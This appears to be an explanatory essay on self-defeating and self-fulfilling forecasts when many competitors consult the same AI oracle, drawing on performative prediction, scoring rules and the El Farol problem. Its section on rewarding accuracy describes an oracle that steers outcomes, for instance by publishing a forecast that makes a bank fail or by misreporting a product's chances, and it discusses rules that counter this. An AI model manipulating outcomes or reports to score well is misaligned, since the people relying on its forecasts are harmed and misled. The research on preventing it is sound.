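# Self-defeating forecasts when many competitors consult the same AI oracle

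## What it means for a shared forecast to defeat itself

A self-defeating forecast is a prediction that fails because people act on it, and that would otherwise have come true or nearly so. Sociologists had described the pattern by the 1940s. It takes a new form when rival firms, investors or governments consult the same AI oracle, meaning a system that many parties ask for forecasts or advice and that takes no action itself. Each competitor's response changes the conditions the others face, so a forecast that would have served any one of them well can ruin them all if they all act on it.

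In a hypothetical market, ten firms decide simultaneously whether to enter. If k firms enter, each earns (5.5 − k) million, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. Without advice, a single firm would enter and earn 4.5 million. Suppose instead that all ten consult the same oracle, which has exact data on demand and costs but doesn't account for its own influence. It forecasts that an entrant will earn 4.5 million. Because that is more than a firm would earn by staying out, all ten enter, and each loses 4.5 million.

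| Entrants (k) | Each entrant earns (million) | All entrants together (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −3 |
| 10 | −4.5 | −45 |

Five firms can profit in this market, but if a sixth enters, all six lose money. The oracle's data contained no mistakes, but its forecast drew in nine extra firms and was off by 9 million, one million for each extra firm.

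### Failed forecasts, fulfilled forecasts and warnings

A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes it wrong, when it would have been correct if kept secret until the market opened. In the example, if the forecast is kept secret, one firm enters and earns 4.5 million, so the forecast is correct. If the oracle had instead misjudged demand, and a lone entrant would really have earned 1.5 million, the forecast would be wrong even if kept secret, so publication would not be the cause of the error.

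In a real market, nobody can run both versions. The ten firms see a forecast of 4.5 million followed by a loss of 4.5 million, and they cannot tell from those two numbers alone whether the forecast was wrong from the start or became wrong because they acted on it. A firm that wrongly assumes the first may pay for better demand data and then lose the same amount again.

The opposite case, the self-fulfilling forecast, is better known. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) told the story of the Last National Bank, which was sound in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency led depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals made it fail. Merton defined such a prophecy as a false belief that prompts "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". The term now covers any forecast that comes true because people act on it, whether or not it was false at the start.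 Merton thought the pattern was peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. He mentioned the self-defeating case only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy".

Merton noted that whoever predicted the bank's collapse could cite the closed doors as proof of having been right all along, and he called the result a "reign of error". Self-defeating forecasts also distort the record, but in the opposite direction. The oracle in the ten-firm market modeled demand perfectly, yet it would score badly on any test of accuracy. A track record is therefore a poor measure of how well a forecaster understands the world when the audience can change the outcome.

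Successful warnings can also be self-defeating forecasts. Before the year 2000, specialists predicted widespread failures in computers whose internal clocks could not handle the new date. Organisations repaired their systems, and the worst did not happen. To the extent that the repairs prevented it, the prediction defeated itself. It differs from the entry forecast in purpose, because people who issue a warning hope it will prove wrong, whereas the ten firms wanted the 4.5 million.

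So a forecast can defeat itself and still do good, even in the same market. Suppose that all ten firms had already planned to enter, and the oracle published a forecast of ten entrants losing 4.5 million each. Five firms withdraw. The remaining five earn 0.5 million apiece, the other five earn nothing, and everyone is better off than before. Both numbers in the forecast were false. (It does not settle which five should withdraw. But if all ten did, each would still have avoided a loss.)

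A true forecast can also do harm. "A firm that enters alone will earn 4.5 million" is true in this market however many firms enter, because it covers only the case of a single entrant. If ten firms act on it together, they lose just as much as they did on the false version. Their joint response harms the competitors, and the forecast being false is at most a symptom of that response.

### Substitutes and complements

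Whether a shared forecast tends to defeat or confirm itself depends largely on how one party's action changes what others gain from doing the same. Economists call actions strategic substitutes when each party gains less from an action as more of the others take it. The standard example is entry into a small market, where firms' responses to a forecast move profits away from the predicted level. A forecast of high profits attracts entrants, who push profits down, while a forecast of heavy losses keeps firms away and leaves the market attractive to any firm that ignored the forecast.

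With strategic complements, an action benefits each party more when more of the others take it. Reversing the sign in the example gives such a case. Ten firms decide whether to adopt a new payment standard, and if k firms adopt, each adopter earns k − 5.5 million. If the oracle forecasts that all ten will adopt, all ten do, and each earns 4.5 million. If it forecasts that none will, none do, since a lone adopter would lose 4.5 million. Either forecast comes true, but the firms together earn 45 million more when the oracle forecasts adoption. The bank run has the same structure, because the reason to withdraw a deposit grows stronger as more people withdraw theirs. So does Merton's other example, in which two nations each think war is inevitable and arm against each other until it comes.

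These are tendencies, and the size of the response matters as much as its direction. If the entry forecast had drawn in only one extra firm, the two entrants would have earned 3.5 million each and the oracle would have looked roughly right. A forecast can also hold among substitutes if it allows for its own effect. If the oracle predicts that five firms will enter and earn 0.5 million each, no single firm can do better by switching. Economists have proved that such self-consistent forecasts exist under certain conditions. Forecasts can also fail among complements. If the oracle predicts that three firms will adopt the payment standard, nobody adopts it, because three adopters would lose 2.5 million each and a fourth would lose 1.5 million.

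### Crowding, shared error and herding

The loss in the ten-firm market is a case of crowding because it arises from many firms acting on the same information, even though that information is correct. Shared error is the loss that arises when many firms act on the same mistake. It can occur without crowding when the firms don't compete. For example, ten firms might each consider building a plant in their own region, where no rival can affect them. If the oracle forecasts a profit of 4.5 million per plant but each plant will actually lose 2 million, all ten firms build and lose money.

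We can tell crowding from shared error by asking how a firm would have fared as the oracle's only client. In the entry market it would have made 4.5 million, so the problem there was crowding. In the plant case it would still have lost 2 million, so the problem was shared error. An oracle with perfect knowledge of demand and costs can therefore cause crowding but not shared error, since it has no mistake to pass on.

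Both losses can occur at once. If demand in the entry market is slightly lower than the oracle estimates, so that each entrant earns 4.5 − k million, the forecast is still 4.5 million but ten entrants lose 5.5 million each. Of the 10 million gap between forecast and result, 9 million comes from the extra entrants and 1 million from the misjudged demand. A better model would eliminate only the 1 million error, and if its reputation for accuracy brought in more clients from the same industry, the crowding would get worse.

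*Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) makes a similar distinction for financial markets. Some returns are hard to forecast because the signal is weak relative to the noise. Others are hard to forecast because when traders find and use an advantage, they change prices and other traders' incentives, which erodes the advantage. The essay calls this "self-defeating prediction at the competitive margin". Its argument is conceptual, and it offers no new estimates of the effect's size.

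The ten firms in the example all enter the market because they rely on a common source. This is different from herding, in which firms copy what they see others do, because here no firm can see any other. Secrecy stops herding, but it doesn't stop firms from acting alike when they share a source. The forecasting platform Metaculus, for instance, hides its professional forecasters' predictions from competing AI programs so that the programs cannot copy them, but two programs that run on the same model can still reach the same answer. In the entry market, secrecy contributes to the problem. If the firms decided one after another in public, the sixth would see that five had already entered, work out that it would lose half a million, and stay out.

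Real episodes often combine a common source with copying. At Merton's bank, depositors heard the same rumour, and as the queue grew, later arrivals could also copy the people already in it.

### AI forecasting in 2026 and who uses it

Firms have little reason to act on bad forecasts, and until recently AI forecasts were clearly worse than those of skilled people, but that has changed within about eighteen months. The best-known comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, scores AI systems against "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) explains that a forecaster who always answers fifty-fifty scores 50 and one who is certain and right every time scores 100. All the groups tested are much closer to 50 than to 100: superforecasters score 68.9, the best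 specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and general-purpose models with no special tuning a little over 61.

The Forecasting Research Institute had already reported in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. It acknowledged that the comparison is weakened because the human forecasts date from 2024 and answer different questions, so it has to adjust for difficulty by extrapolation. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems were being compared with a frozen snapshot. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound.

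Metaculus avoids the problem by giving people and programs the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by an average of 0.26 points a question, a gap well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals finished above every program. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in the separate Metaculus Cup, a program held first place on August 20, 2026, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of those agents. Overall, the best programs seem roughly as good as very good human forecasters.

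A market price is harder to beat. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current price with the question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated in August that 442 forecasters had done worse than the price they were given and that none had reliably beaten it. That gives a trader reason to doubt that the forecast is worth anything. A firm considering a new product usually has no such price, so a forecast at superforecaster level may be the best information available.

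The oracle in the ten-firm market lacked a different skill, the ability to predict what entrants would earn if its forecast were released. That is a conditional and causal question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to expected this skill to improve gradually as the systems get smarter. They thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters on such questions, and would not guess whether they were better or worse than the average smart person. The institute is now studying causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. This lets them actually run the locked-drawer test within the game.

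A few models supply most of the answers. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes how a specialised AI forecaster is usually a leading general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Firms that buy from different forecasting companies may therefore be consulting the same model. Among consumers, ChatGPT had 46.4 percent of the market in May 2026, Gemini 27.7 percent and Claude 10.3 percent, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution*. ChatGPT's share had been above half until March. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 44 percent of American adults ever use ChatGPT and 24 percent ever use Gemini.

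Large companies match the ten firms more closely. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, surveyed 100 executives at such companies. Its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI's share of these companies' spending on models at about 56 percent, with Anthropic and Google gaining. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* adds that 78 percent of the companies use OpenAI's models in production, and describes the market as an oligopoly.

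If that 78 percent held in the example, about eight of the ten firms would share a supplier, and each would lose 2.5 million if all eight entered on its forecast. The 78 percent is only a rough guide to the real risk. A company that uses a model to write code or answer customers may never ask it about entering a market, and two companies that do ask may supply different documents and get different answers. But the other two firms are not necessarily independent, because models from different suppliers can give the same forecast.

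## Whether a published forecast can still come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who read a forecast respond to it and so change the outcome. One of his examples was Professor Moriarty's pursuit of Sherlock Holmes. Holmes takes the train to Dover, and Moriarty sets out to catch him there. Holmes should foresee this and get off at a station on the way. But Moriarty can foresee that too and wait at that station, so Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. If a newspaper that both men read printed Holmes's destination, it would be wrong whichever station it named. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of later work on this problem, note that Morgenstern thought the problem separated forecasts of society from forecasts of nature.

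Holmes has only two choices, whereas a price, a profit or a share of the vote can take intermediate values. The best-known reply to Morgenstern depends on that difference.

### The 1954 theorem

The reply came in two 1954 papers on whether a published forecast can be right even though publishing it changes the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied the price of a commodity in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon studied election polls, which may move voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect).

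The reaction function R gives the outcome p = R(P) that follows each possible published forecast P. A forecast P* is self-consistent if R(P*) = P*. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one such forecast under two assumptions. First, R is bounded, so outcomes stay within some range, and forecasts come from the same range. Second, R is continuous, so a small enough change in the forecast produces only a small change in the outcome. The theorem also covers forecasts of many quantities at once, such as a list of prices.

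If a forecast concerns a single quantity between 0 and 100 and the reaction function R is continuous, at least one forecast will come true when published. This can be seen on a graph with the forecast P on the horizontal axis and the outcome R(P) on the vertical axis, where forecast and outcome agree at every point on the diagonal. When the forecast is 0, the outcome can't be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. When the forecast is 100, the outcome can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. A continuous curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. In algebra, R(P) − P is at least zero when P is 0 and at most zero when P is 100, so it equals zero somewhere in that range.

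Suppose a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if no poll were published, but each point above 50 in a published poll lowers the candidate's share by half a point because supporters stay at home. A poll of 60 percent defeats itself, since the candidate then gets 55. The reaction function, which gives the vote share after a poll of P percent is published, is R(P) = 85 − P/2. R(P) equals P at about 56.7, so a pollster who publishes that number will be right, even though the candidate would have won 60 percent without the poll.

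Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in forecasting social events is getting the unpublished forecast right. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) traces the influence of the 1954 proofs on John Muth, whose theory of rational expectations (1961) assumes that people's forecasts agree on average with the model that generates the outcomes. But the theorem shows only that a self-consistent forecast exists. There may be several, and the proof gives no method for finding one and no reason to think the outcome is good.

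### The ten firms and the role of continuity

In the hypothetical entry market, each of k entrants earns (5.5 − k) million. Suppose that the oracle publishes a forecast of what an entrant will earn, and that the ten firms are identical and respond alike. If the forecast is above zero, all ten enter and each loses 4.5 million. If it is below zero, all ten stay out, although a firm that entered alone would have earned 4.5 million. At exactly zero the firms are indifferent, but if they all break the tie in the same way, they again all enter or all stay out. An entrant's earnings would therefore jump from 4.5 million to −4.5 million as the forecast rises past zero, and no single forecast equals the earnings that would result from publishing it.

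Entry by exactly five firms would still be stable, but a published forecast of 0.5 million reads the same to every firm, and identical firms can't tell from it which five should enter. (Firms that randomise, or an oracle that advises each of them privately, can do better.)

Now suppose the first firm must pay an extra 0.35 million to enter, the second 0.70 million, and so on up to 3.50 million for the tenth. The oracle forecasts earnings before these extra costs, and a firm enters if the forecast is higher than its extra cost.

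| Published forecast (million) | Firms that enter | What each entrant earns before its extra cost (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 8 | −2.5 |
| 4.5 | 10 | −4.5 |

If the oracle forecasts earnings of 1.5 million per firm, exactly four firms enter and each earns that amount. After paying their extra costs, they keep between 0.10 and 1.15 million. The fifth firm reads the same forecast and rightly stays out, because its cost would be 1.75 million.

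The exact match is partly luck. If demand were slightly stronger, so that each of k entrants earned 6 − k million, any forecast from just above 1.40 million up to 1.75 million would draw in four firms, which would earn 2.0 million each. A slightly higher forecast would draw in a fifth firm and cut earnings to 1.0 million each. No forecast would be exactly right, and the best one, 1.75 million, would be 0.25 million too low. With costs spaced this way, an exact forecast exists for only about a quarter of possible demand levels, because the levels that work form bands 0.35 million wide at intervals of 1.35 million.

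This is why small groups can lack the continuity that the theorem requires. Each firm is a large part of the market, so profits move by a million when one firm changes its decision. If a hundred small firms replaced each of these, each with a hundredth of the effect on profits, and their costs were spread evenly over the same range, the jumps would shrink to 10,000. The oracle could then always find a forecast within 10,000 of the result.

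Differences between firms' thresholds smooth the reaction function. A large number of firms isn't enough, because a thousand identical firms would still enter together or stay out together. Firms that get their cost estimates and decision rules from the same oracle may have more similar thresholds, so a shared oracle could weaken the condition that a correct published forecast depends on.

### Objections to the theorem

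The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's use of continuous variables, since votes come in whole numbers. The difference matters for ten firms but hardly at all for a million voters, among whom one vote moves the result by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Aubert also doubted that mathematics could establish facts about society, even facts about what is possible. But the theorem is conditional. A correct forecast exists if people's responses are continuous, and we have to observe people to find out whether their responses are. Finally, he thought the proof redundant because everyone already knew that published election forecasts sometimes come true, but past successes don't explain when to expect another.

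A more serious version of the objection is that people often respond to thresholds. For example, a lender may recall its loans once a predicted default rate passes 5 percent. The overall response can then jump even in a very large population. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* cites Richard Henshel, who argued in 1995 that continuous reaction functions misdescribe social life and that the theorem therefore rarely applies. Simon returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

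Randomising offers a limited solution to the problem of jumps. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can always find forecasts that are right on average, however abruptly people respond, provided that outcomes are bounded. The forecaster can also learn these forecasts efficiently from experience. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point lower if the forecast is above 50 percent. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 50 percent and a very slightly higher number is correct on average.

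For the ten identical firms, the method would have the oracle toss a coin and publish a profit or loss of one dollar. Half the time, all ten firms enter and lose 4.5 million each. The rest of the time, nobody enters, though a lone entrant would have gained 4.5 million. The average outcome is zero, as forecast, but the forecast is wrong by 4.5 million every time. Perdomo draws a similar lesson from his own example, in which the randomised forecast passes a demanding set of statistical tests but explains none of the variation in outcomes. Its squared error is about 0.25, the worst available, while a flat forecast of 0 or 100 percent would have an error of only 0.01.

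To calculate P*, the oracle must also know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that each degree of belief has its own P*, so forecasters may never learn the right one even if it exists. If the ten firms with different costs discount every forecast by even a tenth, they treat 1.5 million as 1.35 million, so only three enter and they earn 2.5 million each. Publishing a higher number wouldn't help, because this market has no self-consistent forecast at that discount.

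K. W. Rothschild examined the effect of imperfect forecasts in 1964, using the cobweb model of farm prices. In that model, farmers plant according to the price they expect, so a high expected price leads to a large harvest and a low price, which then leads to a small harvest and a high price. Rothschild found that if the public forecast was perfect and the market met certain stability conditions, these swings shrank until the price settled, but if the forecast was less than perfect, the price never reached equilibrium. The result is specific to his model, but it shows why the existence of a correct forecast may not help a market whose oracle is only nearly correct.

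Jordan (1980) went further in *On the predictability of economic events*, which models a whole exchange economy under uncertainty and requires a forecast to be statistically correct given the data behind it. He found that such a forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. One general difficulty in such settings is that a forecast based on rich data also reveals something about those data, so changing the forecasting rule changes what traders know as well as what they expect.

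Palacio-Vera's own model gives forecasters a better chance of being right, at least in markets like the ten firms'. He divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing between two roads are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers, so the distinction closely matches the one between strategic substitutes and complements. After each round, people move their expectations a fraction α of the way towards what actually happened. If everyone is a hermit and α is 1, so that people correct the whole of their last error, behaviour swings back and forth for ever. If α is less than 1, the swings die away and the outcome settles at a level that doesn't depend on what anyone first expected. A forecaster who announces that level will eventually be right, even if people only partly believe the forecast.

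Among trackers, almost any forecast comes true if everyone believes it, so there is no such level to discover. The forecaster is limited by credibility. In Palacio-Vera's example, a forecaster announces that seven eighths of people will cooperate, knowing that the true share will be half the announced share. The forecaster therefore correctly expects seven sixteenths to cooperate, even though the public forecast is false.

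The favourable result for hermits depends on people making the same choice repeatedly. Drivers choose a road every morning and can correct their expectations, but a firm that builds a factory because of a bad forecast may not get another chance. The model also assumes a very large number of people, each too small to affect the outcome alone.

### Retraining and performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers came to the same problem by studying models that become less accurate after deployment. For instance, a bank may charge a borrower a higher interest rate because its model labels them as risky, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named the field and introduced its main definitions. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A model is stable if it fits the data that its own use produces at least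 as well as any other model would. A model is optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

The stable forecast and the forecast with the lowest expected error can differ, as a variant of their coin example shows. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is 60 percent, plus 0.3 percentage points for each point by which the published forecast exceeds 50 percent. The stable forecast is about 64.3 percent, which is also the true chance once it is published. But the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 75 percent, which overstates the true chance because publishing it raises that chance to only 67.5 percent. Its expected error is still lower (0.2250 against 0.2296) because it makes the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe steering the world towards outcomes that are easier to forecast as a second way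 to be good at prediction, besides learning how the world works.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that the two solutions are close together when the loss function is well behaved and outcomes respond only weakly to the model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasise in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal without such conditions.

People usually fix a model that has gone wrong by retraining it on fresh data. Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε is less than γ/β. Here ε is the most that the distribution of outcomes can move for each unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function (how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting), and β measures how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data. Each round of retraining multiplies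 the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. They also showed that retraining can fail to converge if γ is zero, if β is not finite, or if ε is at least γ/β.

For an oracle that forecasts one number and minimises squared error, γ and β are equal, and retraining means publishing the last outcome as the next forecast. The condition then requires the outcome to move by less than the forecast does. Two versions of the cobweb market, each with many small firms, show the difference between meeting this condition and failing it. In the first, a forecast of P million leads to a profit of 6 − P/2 million, and the self-consistent forecast is 4 million. In the second, firms respond four times as strongly, so profit is 6 − 2P million and the self-consistent forecast is 2 million.

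| Round | Forecast when profit is 6 − P/2 | Forecast when profit is 6 − 2P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 4.13 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 4.03 | −1.2 |

The first oracle's forecast starts 1 million away from the right answer, and its error halves each round. The second oracle's forecast starts only 0.1 million away, but its error doubles each round. The second oracle would do better with smaller updates. If it moved only halfway from its old forecast to the latest outcome, it would publish 2.1 million, then 1.95 million, then 2.025 million, and would eventually settle at 2 million.

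Simple retraining also fails with the ten firms that have different costs, because they respond too strongly to the forecast. The correct forecast is 1.5 million. If the oracle starts at 2.0 million, five firms enter and earn 0.5 million each. It then publishes 0.5 million, and the single firm that enters earns 4.5 million. When it publishes 4.5 million, all ten enter, and each loses 4.5 million before its extra cost. From then on the forecast alternates between −4.5 and 4.5 million. The oracle never reaches the correct forecast, even though it learns from every outcome. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which no stable forecast exists and retraining makes the forecast alternate endlessly between 1 and 0, as also happens with ten identical firms.

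Competition between oracles adds another source of instability, because each oracle's forecasts change the data that the others learn from. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of rival map applications whose forecasts jointly determine how long a journey takes. It proves that simultaneous retraining finds a stable combination of models, under suitable conditions on the loss and on how strongly the data respond to forecasts. Because retraining does not account for each application's own influence on traffic, this combination need not be a Nash equilibrium, in which no application could gain by changing its model alone. Nash equilibria are harder to find, and the paper's efficient methods for finding them require stricter conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also extends its stability results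 to several learners and mentions navigation apps.

Stability depends on how strongly the outcome responds to all the oracles' forecasts combined. Suppose profit equals 6 million minus 0.3 times the sum of the forecasts, and every oracle publishes the last outcome as its next forecast. With three oracles, the combined response is 0.9 and the forecasts converge. Adding a fourth with the same influence raises the response to 1.2, and the forecasts diverge even though no oracle has changed its method. If the fourth instead drew all its clients from the first three, the combined response would stay at 0.9. Splitting one large oracle into several that learn in the same way would therefore not make the market steadier.

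*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) models predictors whose forecasts affect the outcome, with higher forecasts pushing it down. Each predictor has a weight, such as the capital of a hedge fund that trades on its own forecasts. If the predictors adjust slowly enough, they converge on a solution that is both stable and optimal. But the paper proves that, for any fixed speed of adjustment, the forecasts can become chaotic once the total weight passes a certain level, so that tiny differences in the starting point lead to very different paths. Slower adjustment raises that level, but enough new entrants will still push the total weight past it. In the paper's simulations, slow learners settled at the stable value, while faster learners with a total weight of 14 never settled. The proof of chaos covers a simple case with two features and one learning rule. It shows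 that competition between accurate, adaptive forecasters can make a market unpredictable, but whether real markets are near that point is an empirical question.

### Rewarding an oracle for accuracy

When several forecasts would each come true if published, training an oracle to maximise an accuracy score rewards it for publishing the one that makes the outcome most predictable. Suppose that a bank has a 10 percent chance of failing if the oracle publishes a forecast of 10 percent, and a 99 percent chance if it publishes 99 percent, because depositors panic. Both forecasts are self-consistent, but the expected squared error is 0.09 for the first and about 0.01 for the second. An oracle that chooses purely for accuracy will therefore publish the second and make the bank almost certain to fail. Where two forecasts are equally accurate, as in the earlier example of the payment standard, an accuracy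 score does not favour the one that is better for the firms.

Forecasters normally rely on proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to someone who reports their true beliefs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most of the theory behind these rules assumes that forecasters can't affect the event they predict, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that when forecasters can affect the event, even strictly proper rules can reward them for manipulating the outcome. He also constructed a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in his model of yes-or-no questions.

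The problem is harder for questions with more possible answers. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster expects to happen once the report is made. With two possible outcomes and a limit on the forecaster's influence, a scoring rule can bring the best report as close as desired to a self-consistent one. The paper proves that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. The number of entrants in the ten-firm market has eleven possible values, so the two-outcome result would not cover it.

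*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes using two or more predictors to get around the problem. Suppose a firm must launch one of two products, A with a 50 percent chance of success or B with a 10 percent chance. If a single predictor reports both chances honestly, the firm launches A, and the predictor's expected squared error is 0.25. If the predictor falsely reports that A has only a 5 percent chance, the firm launches B, and the expected error falls to 0.09. The firm doesn't discover that the report was false because it never launches A.

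Under a joint rule, each predictor's reward is its own score minus its rival's, which makes the contest zero-sum. Steering the firm towards the more predictable product improves both scores equally, so neither predictor gains from it. Lying is also risky. If the rival honestly reports that A has a 50 percent chance and the firm acts on the more favourable of the two reports, it launches A anyway and the liar loses. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that this arrangement can elicit honest predictions about the action the firm takes, and that among rules of its kind only zero-sum competition can do so. In toy experiments, models trained under the rule did not learn to manipulate outcomes, and a model that already did so stopped after zero-sum training.

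The main theorem assumes that the predictors have the same beliefs. If one of them knows much less, its score is no longer an effective check, and the better-informed predictor can again gain by steering the outcome. The method also addresses only the oracle's incentive to steer, so it would not have helped in the entry market, where an honest oracle drew in all ten firms.

People may also conform to a machine's prediction for reasons unrelated to scoring. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments, most of them based on a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, with 1,305 participants in total. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held one dollar. The second held three dollars if an AI system had predicted that the person would take it alone, and nothing if it had predicted that the person would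 take both. Since the contents were already fixed, taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. But 41 percent took only the second box when they wrongly thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel had set the contents.

In the last experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. The supposed prediction was always one box for one group and both boxes for the other. Although these predictions were arbitrary, their overall accuracy rose from 50.7 percent in the first round to 59.2 percent in the fifth. Naito and Shirado call the pattern consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

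The whole rise came from the second group, and money can explain much of it. Their second box was empty in every round, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing and had a good reason to take both next time. Faith in the AI is a more plausible explanation for the 30.6 percent of this group who still took only the empty box in the fifth round. The other group found three dollars in the second box every time and could have earned a fourth by defying the prediction, but the share who did so did not change significantly over the five rounds.

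## Why identical reasoning fails when it pays to differ

Competitors can defeat a forecast even if nobody publishes it. If each works out the same forecast privately, they will respond alike, as if they had all read it. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) illustrates this with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that offered Irish music on Thursday nights.

### The El Farol bar and the minority game

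In Arthur's problem, 100 people decide each week, without consulting each other, whether to go to the bar. The evening is pleasant only if fewer than 60 turn up, and they know only how many came in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and otherwise stays at home. Any forecast they all share will therefore be wrong. If they all expect a quiet night, all 100 go, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody does.

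Switching to a more accurate rule doesn't help if everyone switches. If all 100 people expect the same attendance as last week, attendance alternates between 100 and 0, just as entry by the ten firms swung between all and none when the oracle republished each outcome as its next forecast. Anyone who studied the record would notice that attendance always equals the figure from two weeks earlier, but this pattern held only because nobody was using it to predict attendance. If all 100 people start using it after an empty night, they expect a full bar, so they stay at home and the bar is empty again.

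Arthur simulated what happens when people use different rules. He wrote several dozen simple rules for predicting attendance, such as using last week's figure or the average of the last four weeks, and gave each of 100 simulated agents a few at random. Every week, each agent acted on whichever of its rules had been most accurate. Attendance kept changing, but its average always settled at 60. About 40 percent of the rules in use at any time predicted more than 60, and about 60 percent predicted fewer. Arthur explained the balance by imagining that 70 percent of the rules predicted more than 60 for a while. Only about 30 people would then come, so rules that predicted about 30 would prove accurate, and agents who switched to them would return to the bar.

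If all the agents held the same set of rules, they would rank the rules identically and act on the same one, so attendance would be 0 or 100 every week. Competitors who all receive the same oracle's current best forecast are in this position, however many methods the oracle chooses between. In *The Costs of Miscoordination*, a commentary on Arthur's paper, Kets concludes that attendance can reach a steady state only if people keep differing from each other.

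Challet and Zhang (1997), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, reduced the problem to what became known as the minority game. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Each player has a few strategies and uses the one that would have scored best so far. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible recent history. With 101 players, at most 50 can win a round. If they all tossed coins, about 46.5 would win on average. If they all followed the same strategy, they would all choose the same side and nobody would win.

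A varied population can beat the coin-tossers if it has enough variety for its size. According to *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?*, this happens when 2^(M+1) is roughly equal to NS, where N is the number of players, S is the number of strategies each holds, and M is the number of past rounds they look at. For 101 players with two strategies each, NS is 202, so they do best with a memory of about six or seven rounds. If their memory is much shorter, there are too few different strategies for the number of players, and groups of them make the same choices.

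Differing is harder when each option has room for only one player. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) describes a version with as many restaurants as customers, where a customer gets lunch only by arriving at a restaurant alone. Nobody would eat if all the customers followed one rule to the same restaurant. When customers choose at random, about 37 percent of a large population get lunch, and learning from experience can raise that to between 50 and 80 percent.

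### Randomised entry in the ten-firm market

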